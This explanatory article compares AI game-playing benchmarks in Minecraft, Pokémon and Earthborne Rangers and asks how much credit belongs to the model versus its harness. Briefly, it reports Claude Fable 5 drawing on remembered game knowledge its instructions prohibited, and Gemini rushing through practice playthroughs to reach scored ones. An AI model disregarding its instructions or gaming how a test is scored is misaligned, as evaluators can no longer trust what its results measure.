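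The small Qwen 3.5 9B gained little from seeing through rock, because it rarely got as far as the iron pickaxe needed to mine diamonds. The stronger models were better placed to use this help, which is the reverse of the maze results, where the text map helped the weak model but not the strong one.

### Scripts without a model, and a model without scripts

Human-written code can play the whole game without a language model. In May 2021, a scripted bot became the first to finish Minecraft by itself, which by convention means killing the Ender Dragon. It has done this in under three hours, and can collect more than 400 kinds of item from a fresh world, including diamond armour. The bot uses a different pathfinding library from Voyager, so it isn't an exact harness-only baseline, but it shows that a program can score for diamonds, or even for finishing the game, without a model.

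Faldor, Singh and Raileanu (2026), in *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft*, gave four copies of a Google model the standard Mineflayer library with its pathfinding plugin, but no curriculum, strategy or ready-made functions like `mineBlock`. The only instructions about the game were a paragraph telling the agents to defeat the dragon within the rules of survival mode, and a note that they were a team. The agents defeated the dragon after 27 hours, 2,783 programs and 605 deaths.

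The agents were about nine times slower than the scripted bot, but they wrote their own scripts. They divided up the work, built 42 helper functions and shared fixes. One fix for a quirk in Mineflayer's crafting appears in 655 programs. To find the underground portal that leads to the dragon, one agent threw two "eyes of ender", which fly towards the portal, and calculated where their paths would cross. Its estimate was 43 metres from the portal room. In Voyager, by contrast, people had already written the functions for exploring, mining and smelting, along with examples of how to use them.

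Faldor and colleagues state that the library still planned the agents' routes and gave them exact information about the blocks and creatures around them, including blocks behind rock. It also exposed the dragon's internal state, which the agents inspected between attempts while working out rules for fighting it. The model had also learned a lot about Minecraft and Mineflayer in training. This was a single run on Easy difficulty, so it can't show how reliably the agents would win.

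The result is strong evidence that Gemini 4 Argon can write and debug programs towards one goal for more than a day, but weak evidence of how well it searches, because the agents could see through rock whenever they needed ore. The experiment by Yi and colleagues suggests that this ability matters a lot, though Gemini may be better at searching than the models they tested.

Faldor and colleagues also describe two hobby projects that killed the dragon with more help. In one, a Claude Opus 5 agent used 37 high-level Minecraft tools on Normal difficulty. In the other, two models worked together in a world known to be good for fast runs, on Peaceful difficulty, where most monsters don't appear. All three teams could report that "AI beat Minecraft", but we can't infer from any of the three results how well the other teams' models would have done under the same conditions.

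### Playing from the screen

Other agents get no library. VPT, an agent from Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, sees only the screen and controls the mouse and keyboard 20 times a second. It even has to drag ingredients into the right slots to craft an item.

The researchers first recorded about 2,000 hours of people playing, including their key presses and mouse movements. They used these recordings to train a model to infer players' actions from gameplay video, then applied it to 70,000 hours of videos from the internet. A second model learned to imitate the play in these labelled videos. It was then trained by reinforcement learning over about 1.3 million ten-minute games. It collected diamonds in almost 20% of games and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%, compared with 15% and 12% for people given the same goal and time.

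During reinforcement learning, VPT received a reward for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe, so the researchers had supplied the order in which to get the items. In Voyager, GPT-4 supplied the order. VPT had to learn to see, move and search, while Voyager's library handled most of that work.

Dreamer is a series of agents that learn partly by practising inside a model of the game. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023) reports that DreamerV3 was the first to find diamonds from scratch without human recordings or a curriculum that adapts during training. Every copy trained on Minecraft found them within 100 million steps. But DreamerV3 didn't use the ordinary controls. Wang and colleagues list its input as pixels plus data from the game, and its output as a fixed set of actions.

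Its successor, Dreamer 4, does use the mouse and keyboard. Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, trained it entirely on recorded play. Getting diamonds takes more than 20,000 actions, and Dreamer 4 was the first agent to do it without practicing in the real game.

| Agent | What it observes | What it controls | What "obtained a diamond" means |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
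| VPT | Screen | Mouse and keyboard | It learned to play from videos and practice, with rewards for each step |
| DreamerV3 | Screen and game data | A fixed set of actions | It discovered how through trial and error, without human examples |
| Dreamer 4 | Screen | Mouse and keyboard | It learned from recordings alone |
| Voyager | Text, with buried ore available to its tools | Programs that call a library | GPT-4 planned the steps and wrote code for them |

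The numbers aren't comparable either, because Wang and colleagues count rounds of prompting, Baker and colleagues count ten-minute games, and the DreamerV3 result is reported in training steps. Wang and colleagues declined to compare Voyager directly with agents that play from pixels because Voyager relies on Mineflayer's high-level functions, and wrote that they weren't trying to solve 3D perception or motor control. Headlines about "the first AI to get a diamond" usually omit these differences.

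*VistaWise* (2025) argues that language-model agents should also give up the library, because an ideal agent would rely on vision and use the mouse and keyboard as people do. Its own agent reads the screen using a vision component trained on fewer than 500 labelled frames. But the researchers still supply a library of mouse and keyboard skills, and the language model fills in the details.

### When only the planning counts

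High-level commands are still a good way to test whether a model can plan. Making the model aim a mouse would only add noise, since a model that planned perfectly could fail because its aim was poor. *Collaborating Action by Action* (2025) defends high-level commands on these grounds, arguing that low-level actions are closer to how people play but have required extensive game-specific training, whereas commands let a language model reason about a longer task. Its framework, MINDcraft, also makes agents ask for most of the information they need, so they have to decide what is worth knowing.

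The reply works well for walking, digging and crafting. It works less well for finding ore, which also involves planning. A player who doesn't know where the ore is has to decide where to dig, how long to continue and when to try another area. A function that returns the ore's location removes those decisions. *MineNPC-Task* (2026), a set of tasks for Minecraft assistants, lets agents read all blocks in the loaded area and calls this a "practical proxy for line-of-sight". The results from Yi and colleagues suggest that it is a poor proxy for buried blocks.

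*Plancraft* (Dagan, Keller and Lascarides, 2024) avoids the problem by leaving out Minecraft's world, so the model doesn't have to move around or search for materials. In each crafting task, the model gets an inventory and a target item and must move the right ingredients into the right slots. The model can receive the inventory as text or as an image, which separates planning from vision. It can also look up recipes in the Minecraft Wiki, and the benchmark includes an "oracle retriever" so that researchers can test the effect of giving the model the right recipes.

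Plancraft also includes a handcrafted planner, which provides a comparison with no language model. The models of 2024 struggled with tasks that the planner was built to solve. According to *Agents that Matter* (2026), the current version has 580 test examples. Some are impossible by design, so to pass them a model has to notice that no sequence of recipes will work, rather than recite a familiar list of steps.

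Most other recent benchmarks vary the harness's help less. *Orak* (2025) sets eight crafting goals, from a crafting table to a portal, and gives models the same kind of high-level functions as Voyager. *OpenKAGE* (2026) provides only basic actions, so agents must write their own equivalents of `mineBlock`, but it still describes the world as text. It also states rules, such as the light level at which monsters appear, and leaves agents to apply them. *PillagerBench* (2025), a competition between teams, accepts both scripted and language-model agents, which makes it easy to compare the two.

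Planning scores also depend on what a model already knows. *MineExplorer* (2026) criticises Minecraft benchmarks for relying on knowledge specific to the game. Many guides describe the route from wood to iron, so GPT-4 may have remembered that mining iron ore requires a stone pickaxe instead of working it out. Wang and colleagues tested Voyager in new worlds, but the recipes were the same. Changing the recipes and giving every model the new list would test planning better. The library could still do all the walking and digging, as long as it didn't reveal where the ore was.

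## Pokémon: maps, pathfinding and game memory

Like Minecraft, the Pokémon role-playing games require a player to explore a large world while keeping track of a long plan. The player walks around a map seen from above, catches creatures and trains them to fight in turn-based battles. Beating a "gym leader" earns a badge, and the player needs eight badges to reach the final battles. The route leads through caves, mazes and locked buildings, where language models have got stuck for weeks at a time.

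Developers run the games in an emulator, a program that imitates the console. A harness can use the emulator to take screenshots, press buttons and read the game's memory, which holds the player's exact position, the state of the team and the squares that block movement.

### Claude and Gemini in 2025

In early 2025, Anthropic promoted Claude 3.7 Sonnet partly on its progress in Pokémon Red. By April, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had got nearly twice as far in Pokémon Blue, an almost identical game, using about 68,000 actions to Claude's 215,000. Each model had its own harness, so this was not a clean comparison of the models. *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* (Bradshaw, 2025) compares the two setups.

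| | Claude | Gemini |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Screenshot | With an overlay | With an overlay and more detailed text labels |
| Game memory | Key values, as text | Key values, as text |
| Map | None | Text minimap |
| Navigation | A tool that walks to a chosen square on the screen | A second copy of Gemini that plans routes |
| Critic | A second copy of Claude | A second copy of Gemini |

Both models also got written advice on how to approach the game, a place to save notes and automatic summaries of earlier play.

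It is unclear whether Claude or Gemini had the better navigation tool. Bradshaw thought Claude's was arguably better because it always reached a valid square. A commenter replied that Claude's tool stopped at the edge of the screen, so Claude still had to work out how to get around a long wall, whereas Gemini's pathfinder could cross half a map that Gemini had already explored. In the pathfinder's prompt, the developer specified a breadth-first search, which checks every square one step away, then every square two steps away, and so on. Gemini had to carry out this search in its written reasoning.

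The developer, independent engineer Joel Zhang, kept changing the harness during the run. He asked viewers not to treat the run as a benchmark, and when someone asked why Gemini was doing so much better than Claude, he answered, "Better framework, in my opinion."

There are other plausible explanations. *Research Notes* (2025) ran Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 in nearly the same harness, and its anonymous author wasn't convinced that Gemini was meaningfully better than Claude. Claude's run had stalled at a tree that the player has to cut down, which Claude couldn't tell apart from other trees. The author suspected that Gemini had simply seen it. *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* (2026) instead credits Gemini's memory of the game, since Gemini knew that the way out of one city was a tree on the east side. With one run per model, we can't choose between these explanations. Bradshaw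 estimated that a rigorous test would take at least ten full playthroughs, and perhaps a year.

### Help with seeing and help with planning

The models of 2025 could hardly make out the game's graphics. In *Research Notes*, all three models usually began by walking to a bed or a plant in the first room, mistaking it for the staircase, and then wandered for 50 to 70 actions. Much of a Pokémon harness compensates for this weakness, but some of it also handles planning.

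| Aid | What it helps with | What the model still has to do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinates printed on the screenshot | Seeing | Recognise objects, choose a destination and a route |
| Colours marking walls and open ground | Seeing | Choose a destination and a route |
| Location name from the game's memory | Knowing where it is | Decide where to go |
| Tool that walks to a square on the screen | Short routes | Choose a series of nearby destinations |
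| Pathfinder for the whole map | Long routes | Choose a destination |
| Critic that steps in when the model is stuck | Planning | Judge the critic's suggestion |
| List of objectives | Planning | Carry them out |

*Research Notes* describes adding several of these aids one after another. With the colours, the models tried to walk through walls less often, but still did so. Without the location name, they invented locations, and even with it they sometimes concluded that the name was wrong. ASCII maps probably did more harm than good, even when the harness took them from the game's memory. This makes it less obvious that the text minimap explains Gemini's lead, although Zhang's version may have been easier to read. The navigation tool made little difference because Claude rarely used it. These are one person's impressions from a few runs, which cost about $30 per 2,000 steps, so they aren't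 enough to estimate the size of any effect.

A visual aid can also reveal things that a player couldn't see. Human players usually light up Rock Tunnel, a dark cave, with a move called Flash. A commenter on *A year late Claude finally beats Pokemon* pointed out that Claude's harness highlighted the walkable squares there even without Flash. The overlay is privileged information in this case, as it is in the dark maze. Claude Opus 4.7 didn't realise it had this advantage and left the tunnel to fetch Flash.

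### The PokéAgent Challenge

Karten, Grigsby and colleagues (2026), in *The PokeAgent Challenge*, tried to make such runs comparable. They describe a harness along five dimensions:

S(A) = (S, T, M, F, Φ)

For an agent A, the S on the right is the state the model receives, T its tools, M its memory, F the feedback it gets on its own decisions, and Φ any fine-tuning, meaning further training for the game. The paper's table of earlier systems shows how much these components differed. For example, Claude's harness kept its notes in files, while GPT's had a goal tracker and a minimap that the model built itself. Projects even used the words "step", "action" and "turn" differently.

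The challenge has a speedrunning track where agents play Pokémon Emerald up to the first gym leader as fast as possible. In the organisers' harness for this track, a central model keeps a plan of the route and uses tools and sub-agents, which are further model calls with specialised prompts.

The main navigation tool uses A*, a standard search algorithm. A* gives each square a score

f = g + h

where g is the number of steps taken to reach the square and h is an estimate of the steps remaining that is never too high, such as the distance if there were no walls. It always extends the route with the lowest f, which leads it to a shortest path without searching the whole map. The model supplies the destination.

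A knowledge base stores what the model has learned, such as the location of a useful item, and retrieves the entries rated most important. One sub-agent chooses moves in battle and another handles gym puzzles. A verification sub-agent checks that the model has completed an objective before it moves on. When the model is stuck, a reflection sub-agent compares the model's beliefs with the knowledge base and with the game's map data, which may include places the player hasn't seen. The organisers also tried letting the model search a Pokémon wiki, but removed the search because the model sometimes applied advice meant for another version of the game.

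Karten and colleagues report that the models they tested made effectively no progress without a harness. The models wandered, repeated failed actions or got stuck in conversations. The harness could hardly have played alone either, because its planner and sub-agents are calls to a model. The interaction was the reverse in poker, where GPT-5.5 and the PokerSkill rules did equally well alone and their gains overlapped.

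Three coding harnesses, Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI, did worse than the specialised harness with the same models. They had a map and a pathfinder too, so a lack of navigation help doesn't explain the difference. Over thousands of decisions, the models lost track of their progress in the game. Karten and colleagues blame weak long-term memory and insufficiently detailed plans. This is plausible, but they report no runs that remove the knowledge base or the sub-agents one at a time.

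Newer models can get this far in a general coding harness. *SpeedrunBench* (Fujinuma, Kamahori and colleagues, 2026) tested models in one such harness, OpenCode. Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6-sol and Grok 4.6 all reached the first badge in Pokémon Blue, taking 160,021, 283,474 and 477,140 frames of game time respectively. The human record is about 40,435 frames. Kimi K3 got stuck long before the gym.

Fujinuma and colleagues also gave models a recording of Opus 5's run and 200 rounds to edit it. Every model finished at around 395% of the record time, almost exactly the same as the original recording. The similar scores don't show that the models were equally good at Pokémon, because they all started from the same route.

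### Different models in the same harness

Gemini 3 Flash was the fastest model in the organisers' harness, reaching and beating the first gym leader in about 2 h 24 min on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 took between 6 h 25 min and 20 h 45 min. Average human players took 1 h 22 min, and the best human speedrunner took 18 min.

As in the Diplomacy ranking, the models all had the same help. But the gap between Gemini and Claude reflects response speed as well as skill at Pokémon, because the game keeps running while a model generates its reply. A model that replies quickly can make more mistakes and still finish sooner. Gemini 3 Flash needed more actions than Gemini 3 Pro but finished in less time, so ranking them by actions instead of hours would reverse their order.

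The public competition shows how much the word "pathfinder" can hide. Twenty-two teams made valid submissions, and six beat the gym leader.

| Entry | What chose the actions | Time |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Heatz | A network trained from scripts that a language model wrote | 40:13 |
| Hamburg PokéRunners | A network trained by reinforcement learning | 1:14:43 |
| Anthonys | A language model, with routes computed from the game's memory | 1:29:17 |
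| Deepest | Gemini 2.5 Flash, with routes computed from explored squares | 2:04:29 |

Anthonys and Deepest both used A*. Anthonys read the walkable squares from the game's memory, which can reveal the way through a place the player hasn't visited. Deepest searched only squares the agent had already seen, so its routes were derived facts. Both count as a pathfinding tool on the five dimensions. Deepest also supplied a guidebook with strategic advice, such as which starting creature to choose against the first gym leader, and pictures of buildings that are hard to recognise. It needed 649 steps, the fewest of any team that finished, but Gemini shouldn't get all the credit for that efficiency.

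### Scripts turned into a network

The winning entry, Heatz, used a language model mainly before the run. The method had three stages.

The language model divided the game into subgoals and wrote a test for each. The test for "get out of the house" checked that the current location's name no longer contained "house". The model then wrote a script to achieve each subgoal. A simple script might press A while a text box is open and otherwise walk down. Some scripts queried a small vision model about the screen, and others included their own search for a short path. If a script failed, the language model read a log of what happened and revised the script or the subgoal.

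Third, the team trained neural networks to imitate successful runs of the scripts and improved them by reinforcement learning. During this reinforcement learning, the script chose the action with a probability that fell from 10% to zero. The networks found shorter routes, skipped unnecessary battles and got through menus faster.

The language model deserves credit for breaking up the task and for the first working solutions, much like the model in AutoHarness that wrote programs to play text games. The trained network played the game. We can't divide the credit between them without knowing how long the scripts took by themselves, which Karten and colleagues don't report. The Hamburg team's network beat the average human without a language model, but it is only a rough comparison because it also used a different training algorithm.

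### Battles with a search built in

The challenge's other track uses two-player battles on Pokémon Showdown, an online simulator. Each player has about nine options per turn, both choose at once, and parts of the opponent's team stay hidden until they come into play.

The organisers' harness grew out of *PokéChamp* (Karten, Nguyen and Jin, 2025), which combines a language model with minimax search. Minimax chooses the action with the best outcome if the opponent gives the strongest reply:

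V_d(s) = max_a min_b V_{d−1}(s′)

Here s is the current position, a and b are the two players' actions, and s′ is the position they lead to. The search stops after d turns, and the language model then evaluates each resulting position. The harness looks ahead, so the model doesn't have to predict on its own that an attractive attack would lose to the obvious reply.

The prompt also includes statistics on how often human players give each creature particular moves and abilities. For example, the prompt might show that 89% of players give the opponent's creature a certain attack. Grigsby, Xie and colleagues (2025) note in *Human-Level Competitive Pokémon via Scalable Offline Reinforcement Learning with Transformers* that the prompts also contain damage calculations. The damage figures are mostly derived facts. The usage statistics resemble poker's VPIP, except that they describe players in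 general rather than this opponent.

With all this help, Llama 3.1 8B won 64% of its battles against the best earlier language-model bot, which used the much larger GPT-4o. Karten and colleagues later tested three small models in this harness and in a newer one. The newer harness can also run the search, but according to their appendix, they used it in these tests for direct prompting. The table gives each agent's expected win rate against a random opponent from a pool of language-model agents.

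| Model | Direct prompting | PokéChamp harness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3 1B | 13% | 42% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 25% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 33% | 41% |

The gap between the best and worst of the three models shrinks from 20 percentage points to 6, and Llama goes from first to last. The weakest model gains the most, which suggests that the harness supplies skills that the stronger models already partly had. The appendix gives different figures for Gemma 3 1B (29% and 53%), but the gain is similar.

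Stronger models' scores vary widely with direct prompting. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 91%, GPT-5.2 90%, Claude Opus 4.6 70% and Claude Sonnet 4.6 55%. The results don't include these models in the PokéChamp harness, so they don't show whether the search would narrow those gaps too.

A harness-only baseline would keep the search and replace the model's judgement of positions with a simple formula. FoulPlay, which won one of the competition's two formats, came fairly close to this. It is a search program with a hand-written evaluation function and no language model, and it won its final 50–14. All the top entries used search or reinforcement learning. Language-model agents ran short of time and often switched to simpler fallback methods, so their ratings include moves the model didn't properly choose.

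### Finishing the game in 2026

Beating Pokémon doesn't require a language model. A commenter on Bradshaw's post mentions PokeBotBad, a scripted bot that finished the game in 1 hour 48 minutes in 2017, faster than any human at the time. A small neural network beat Pokémon Red in early 2025.

An AI system can also get help from another model. *Developer says AI decision model Jev beat Pokémon Red* (Downing, 2026) reports that Jev, which isn't a language model, finished the game in under a week. Jev picked from a list of choices, and Claude Opus 5 coached it through dead ends. Some of the credit belongs to Opus 5 and to whatever produced the list, which could have left out many bad moves.

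Other developers have been removing help, partly because a run with less help is a better test of the model, as *Claude Plays Pokemon Opus 4.5 follow up* (2026) argues. Around March 2026, Gemini finished Pokémon Blue without the minimap, the ready-made pathfinding and boulder-puzzle agents, or the precomputed list of walkable squares. It could still write its own Python scripts to find routes, and it deserves more of the credit for that than for using the old pathfinder.

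Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in May 2026, over a year after Claude's first public attempt. Its harness no longer had a critic or hints about the graphics, but had two new tools, one for zooming in on the screen and one for storing screenshots. Opus 4.6 had spent months in Victory Road, a cave near the end where the player pushes boulders onto switches. Opus 4.7 could see the switches without zooming in, which is fairly good evidence that the better model mattered more there than the zoom tool.

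One viewer disagreed that poor vision was the main problem, because Opus 4.6 had sometimes noticed the switch and dismissed it as decoration, which is a failure of reasoning. Opus 4.5 had made a similar mistake in an office building, where it took more than 50,000 steps to pick up a key lying on the floor. The harness had labelled the key, but visual aids can't fix errors of reasoning, and Opus 4.5 was convinced that items on the ground were worthless.

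Other changes make it hard to say how much Opus 4.7 improved overall. The new harness let the model press more buttons in one step, which makes its step count look better next to those of earlier models. Opus 4.7 was also lucky to throw away an item that teaches Dig, a move earlier Claude models had used to escape from caves, undoing their progress. Nobody seems to have run Opus 4.6 in the new harness, which would be the obvious check.

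### Screenshots only

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Red, from raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. This is close to a baseline for the model alone on a full game, and a large improvement on the early models that could barely leave the first room. But Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of attempts or the cost.

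Hu, in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased* (2026), built a harness to fit the description "vision-only" and published its code and logs. That description can be unreliable. Hu examined nine open-source Pokémon harnesses and found that some advertised as giving the model only the screen also put coordinates from the game's memory into the prompt. One didn't show the model any screenshots.

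In Hu's harness, each prompt contains one screenshot and the model's own notes. The model can press buttons or rewrite the notes, and it summarises its recent history every 20 turns. The instructions include general advice, such as not repeating a failed action, but nothing about where to go. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 decisions, which cost $65.40, and was heading to the next area when the run ended at 2,000 decisions. This single run covered only the start of the game, so it supports Anthropic's claim but doesn't confirm that Fable 5 can finish the game.

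The logs also show that Fable 5 had prior knowledge of the game. It wrote down which city to visit and what to collect there 141 turns before the game gave it the item, and it predicted which creature its rival would choose. Its instructions prohibited relying on remembered knowledge. The same facts would have been strategic advice if a harness had printed them, as Deepest's guidebook did. Because the knowledge came from the model, Fable 5 deserves the credit for finishing, but the run is weaker evidence that it could explore an unfamiliar world.

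In *Fable 5 Plays Pokémon Sapphire Vision-Only*, Hu (2026) removed some of the remaining advice, including how many buttons to press at a time. Fable 5 progressed faster than it had in FireRed, so it probably didn't need that advice, though Sapphire is a different game that it also remembered well. In *The Brave Wanderer*, Hu tested the same model and harness on a fan-made Pokémon game released in January 2026, so that memory would help less. The story and maps were new, but the model could still use what it knew about how Pokémon games work.

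## Earthborne Rangers: giving the model a strategy guide

Earthborne Rangers is a board game in which the player explores a wilderness, gets past obstacles and pursues objectives, almost entirely by playing cards. It is obscure enough that models probably haven't memorised how to play it well. Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) introduced EBR-bench, a benchmark that mainly tests whether models learn from playing the game repeatedly. One experiment also gave them an expert's advice.

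In the original version, from July 2026, each model played the first five days of the game's campaign 10 or 30 times. In each playthrough, it could achieve up to 21 objectives by completing missions, unlocking rewards and reaching certain events. Only the last fifth of the playthroughs counted, so the model could use the others to experiment. The harness supplied the rulebook, a card database, a map and a place to keep notes. Models with weak vision also got a text tool that finds routes on the map. Those routes are derived facts, but otherwise the setup was close to a bare-model baseline.

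An experienced human player had recently achieved 20 of the 21 objectives. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored far lower, and their scores stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs.

### Running out of cards

The models' main tactical weakness was managing "fatigue", the game's version of damage. Creatures and obstacles that the player doesn't deal with cause fatigue, which removes cards from the top of the player's deck. The day ends when the deck runs out, so a careless player has fewer cards and less time.

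| Player | Fatigue per round | Rounds per day |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert human | 0.6 | 15 |
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 | 2.1 | 7.7 |
| Random play | 3.5 | 5.3 |

Decks have 24 cards, and a simple formula reproduces all three of Epoch AI's estimates:

rounds per day = 24 / (1 + f)

Here f is the average fatigue per round, and the 1 stands for a card that the player uses up each round anyway. The two models are almost halfway from random play to the expert on fatigue but only a quarter of the way on rounds, because each reduction in fatigue adds more rounds than the last. Cutting fatigue from 2.1 to 1.6 adds about 1.5 rounds per day, while cutting it from 1.1 to 0.6 adds 3.6. A model could therefore play noticeably better without getting much more time to pursue objectives.

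Epoch AI found that the models often chased objectives recklessly and left useful cards unplayed, whereas the expert first dealt with threats using as few resources as possible. But fatigue presumably depends on the deck and the route as well as on how well someone plays each turn. It can also be low because a model has stopped trying. Gemini had very little fatigue in playthroughs 21 to 24 because it was ending them as fast as it could to get to the ones that counted.

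The models also explored few decks, though the best deck might allow twice the score of the worst. Players choose from four backgrounds, four specialties and two roles, which makes 32 broad types of deck. Each model used a single type for between 50% and 100% of its practice playthroughs. Opus 4.8 tried only about a quarter as many decks as the older Opus 4.1, so its low score could come from a poor strategy, poor play within each turn, or both.

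### An expert's advice

Supplying the strategy should remove the first of these problems. Epoch AI gave the models all the tactical and strategic advice one experienced player could think of. The models achieved between 2 and 3.5 more objectives, depending on the model, but remained well below the expert's 20. Epoch AI considered this a modest effect for something that "essentially hands models the answer key".

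A strategy guide is most useful when the same situations always recur. In a card game, the player draws different cards each time and has to work out how the advice applies. Someone who knows to deal with threats using few resources must still recognise which creature is a threat and decide which card to use on it. The Earthborne Rangers guide left far more to the model than PokerSkill, whose code matched its rules to each hand, or the attack prompts in Diplomacy, which mainly had to correct one habit.

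Whether the gain was modest also depends on where the models started. Li, Liu and colleagues use a measure that takes this into account in a test of written guidance for professional tasks, *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They divide the gain by the room for improvement:

g = (p_with − p_without) / (1 − p_without)

where p is the share of tasks passed, with or without the guidance. Suppose a model achieved 7 of the 21 objectives by itself and 10.5 with the guide. Then g = (0.50 − 0.33) / (1 − 0.33), or 25%. The average in SkillsBench was 25.5%, for guidance that deliberately contained no answers. On these assumed scores, the best result with the guide would be an ordinary one for expert advice, but a poor one for an answer key.

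The fatigue figures suggest why the guide didn't help more, but Epoch AI's report gives them only for runs without the guide. If fatigue stayed near 2.1 with the guide, the models were failing to apply its advice during their turns. If it fell to 1 and the scores barely moved, the problem was something else, perhaps the choice of objectives.

The advice may also have been incomplete. Experts can't always explain what they do, and a player who keeps fatigue at 0.6 may rely on habits that the guide leaves out. Giving the same guide to human beginners would be a good check. If they improved by ten objectives, the models were bad at using advice. If they improved by three, the guide was probably not very helpful.

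The estimates are also noisy, because Epoch AI ran each model only one to three times under the original method. All three models improved with the guide, so it probably helped, but we shouldn't read much into the difference between 2 and 3.5.

### When advice becomes a script

On 27 July, Epoch AI replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists explicit steps for a high score. *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*, the benchmark's current page, describes the new guide as an "answer sheet" that reflects how an expert would play. Epoch AI says the new guide improved scores more than the first one did, but gives no figure with that statement. In September, it removed the charts that tracked the guide's effect, and it now analyses those experiments internally.

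Some of the larger effect may have come from other changes in the same update. Epoch AI began to count the better of a model's last two playthroughs instead of the average of the last fifth. It also let the record of play grow much longer before the harness replaced it with a summary (compaction). In later tests, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher with earlier compaction (2.8 objectives, about as much as the first guide added), while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower.

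Still, it would be surprising if a recommended deck and a list of steps didn't help more than general advice. What the gain says about the model depends on how many decisions the guide leaves open. Guidance for this game could take at least five forms:

| Guidance | What the model still has to do | What a large gain would suggest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Keep fatigue low" | Work out how | It had overlooked a goal it was able to pursue |
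| "Deal with threats cheaply before pursuing objectives" | Recognise threats and compare costs | It can apply a principle to new situations |
| A complete deck | Play the deck well | Its own choice of deck was holding it back |
| A list of places and objectives, in order | Play the turns in between | It lacked a good plan but can follow one |
| The card to play in every situation | Read the situation and look up the card | It can follow directions |

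The last form is fully a script, since a short program could follow it without any judgement about the game. Epoch AI's revised guide seems to combine the third and fourth forms. It largely settles the strategy, so it can be a script for planning. For tactics it can only be advice, because it can't settle every turn when the cards come up in a different order each game.

To measure how close the revised guide comes to a script, Epoch AI could write a program that builds the recommended deck, heads for each place on the list and otherwise plays random legal cards. This should take little extra work, since Epoch AI already had random play as a reference for fatigue. If the program scored nearly as well as a model with the guide, most of the credit should go to the expert who wrote the guide. If the program ran out of cards on the way to the second objective, the model's decisions within each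 turn would deserve much more of the credit.

A single document can also range from hints to a script. *TextQuests* (2025), a benchmark of classic text adventures, gives the model the games' official hint booklets in one condition. For a control panel in *Zork I*, the first hint is that the player can turn a bolt, the second is that this takes a wrench, and the third is that the player must activate the panel. A human reader could stop after the first hint and solve the rest, but the model receives the whole booklet at once.

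SkillsBench tries to limit its guidance to advice, without giving away answers. The guidance must cover a class of problems and be written independently of the benchmark. Automatic checks reject guidance that contains a task's file names, expected outputs or exact commands. Li and colleagues warn that without such rules the guidance could become a hidden answer key, and the benchmark would measure only how well models follow instructions.

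Scripts are useful in practice, though. *Learning by Doing* (2026) tests Zep Agent Skills, a product that turns records of successful runs into written procedures so that a cheap model can repeat what a stronger one has worked out. The procedures raised the pass rate in all 26 comparisons. They helped most when they drew on a successful run of the same task. That is good for a company with repetitive work, but it is weak evidence about whether the cheap model could handle a new task.

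### Discovering a strategy and using one

EBR-bench involves three abilities: discovering a strategy, using one that somebody else supplies, and carrying out single turns. A model may use a good strategy well even if it couldn't have found it, or may have a good strategy and still waste its cards. The guide experiment removes the need to discover a strategy. To test single turns separately, researchers could give models saved positions from the middle of a day, along with the current plan, and compare their next few moves with an expert's.

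For discovery, Epoch AI now compares a model's score after practice with its score when it has to do well immediately:

learning score = S₁₀ − S₂

Here S₁₀ is the better score from the last two of ten playthroughs, and S₂ is the better score from two playthroughs in a separate run with no practice. In July, the learning scores were negative or indistinguishable from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one version of the test, and other leading models gained two or three. The title of Epoch AI's first report is therefore out of date. The learning score doesn't separate discovery from execution, because eight practice playthroughs could teach a model a better plan, better tactics or both.

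Much of the improvement seems to come from better notes. Generality Labs, an organisation that audits benchmarks, reviewed EBR-bench in July and found that the models' notes contained contradictions and were full of anecdotes instead of long-term strategies. It suggested forcing the models to reorganise their notes regularly. Epoch AI declined because it considers keeping good notes part of the ability under test. A harness that prompted a model to reorganise its notes would help it a little in discovering strategies, while one that supplies a strategy guide leaves it very little to discover.

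SkillsBench shows that models are much better at using guidance than producing it. Expert-written guidance raised the average pass rate from 33.9% to 50.5% across 18 combinations of model and harness. In three of these combinations, Li and colleagues also had the model write its own guidance before working from it.

| Model and harness | Effect of expert guidance (points) | Effect of the model's own guidance (points) |
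| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.7 in Claude Code | +18.2 | −8.1 |
| GPT-5.5 in Codex | +19.7 | −11.3 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro in Gemini CLI | +24.8 | −11.5 |

Some of the models' guidance was confidently wrong. In other cases the model never opened what it had written, or the writing took effort away from the task. This SkillsBench test is harsher than EBR-bench because the models wrote the guidance before solving the task and had no practice to draw on. *MUSE-Autoskill* (2026) reported better results with a different setup. Codex did better with its own guidance than with none, and Claude Code scored 75.5% with its own, only slightly less than with human-written guidance. Models can evidently write useful guidance in some conditions, so the SkillsBench result shouldn't be taken as a general limit.

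A model also needs skill to use guidance. The weakest model in SkillsBench, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, passed 16% of tasks unaided and gained 4.1 points from the experts' help, the least of any model. Similarly, the small Qwen model in Minecraft rarely got far enough to benefit from seeing through rock.

### The overpowered card

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra achieved a perfect score in more than half its attempts by exploiting a single card, according to a summary on Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's reports. This strategy made careful play much less important because the card lets a player bypass much of the game's fatigue management and travel. Earlier models had used the card, but none had worked out its full potential.

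The best human player had found the same approach. Epoch AI recruited 15 people with varying experience of the game for a study in July and August, and paid them $30 an hour to play under nearly the same conditions as the models. Two dropped out, and the best of the other 13 scored 21 out of 21. The benchmark therefore no longer compares models with just one person, although the participants came from its creators' networks. Epoch AI reports that leading models now score above the median human on average and occasionally match the best.

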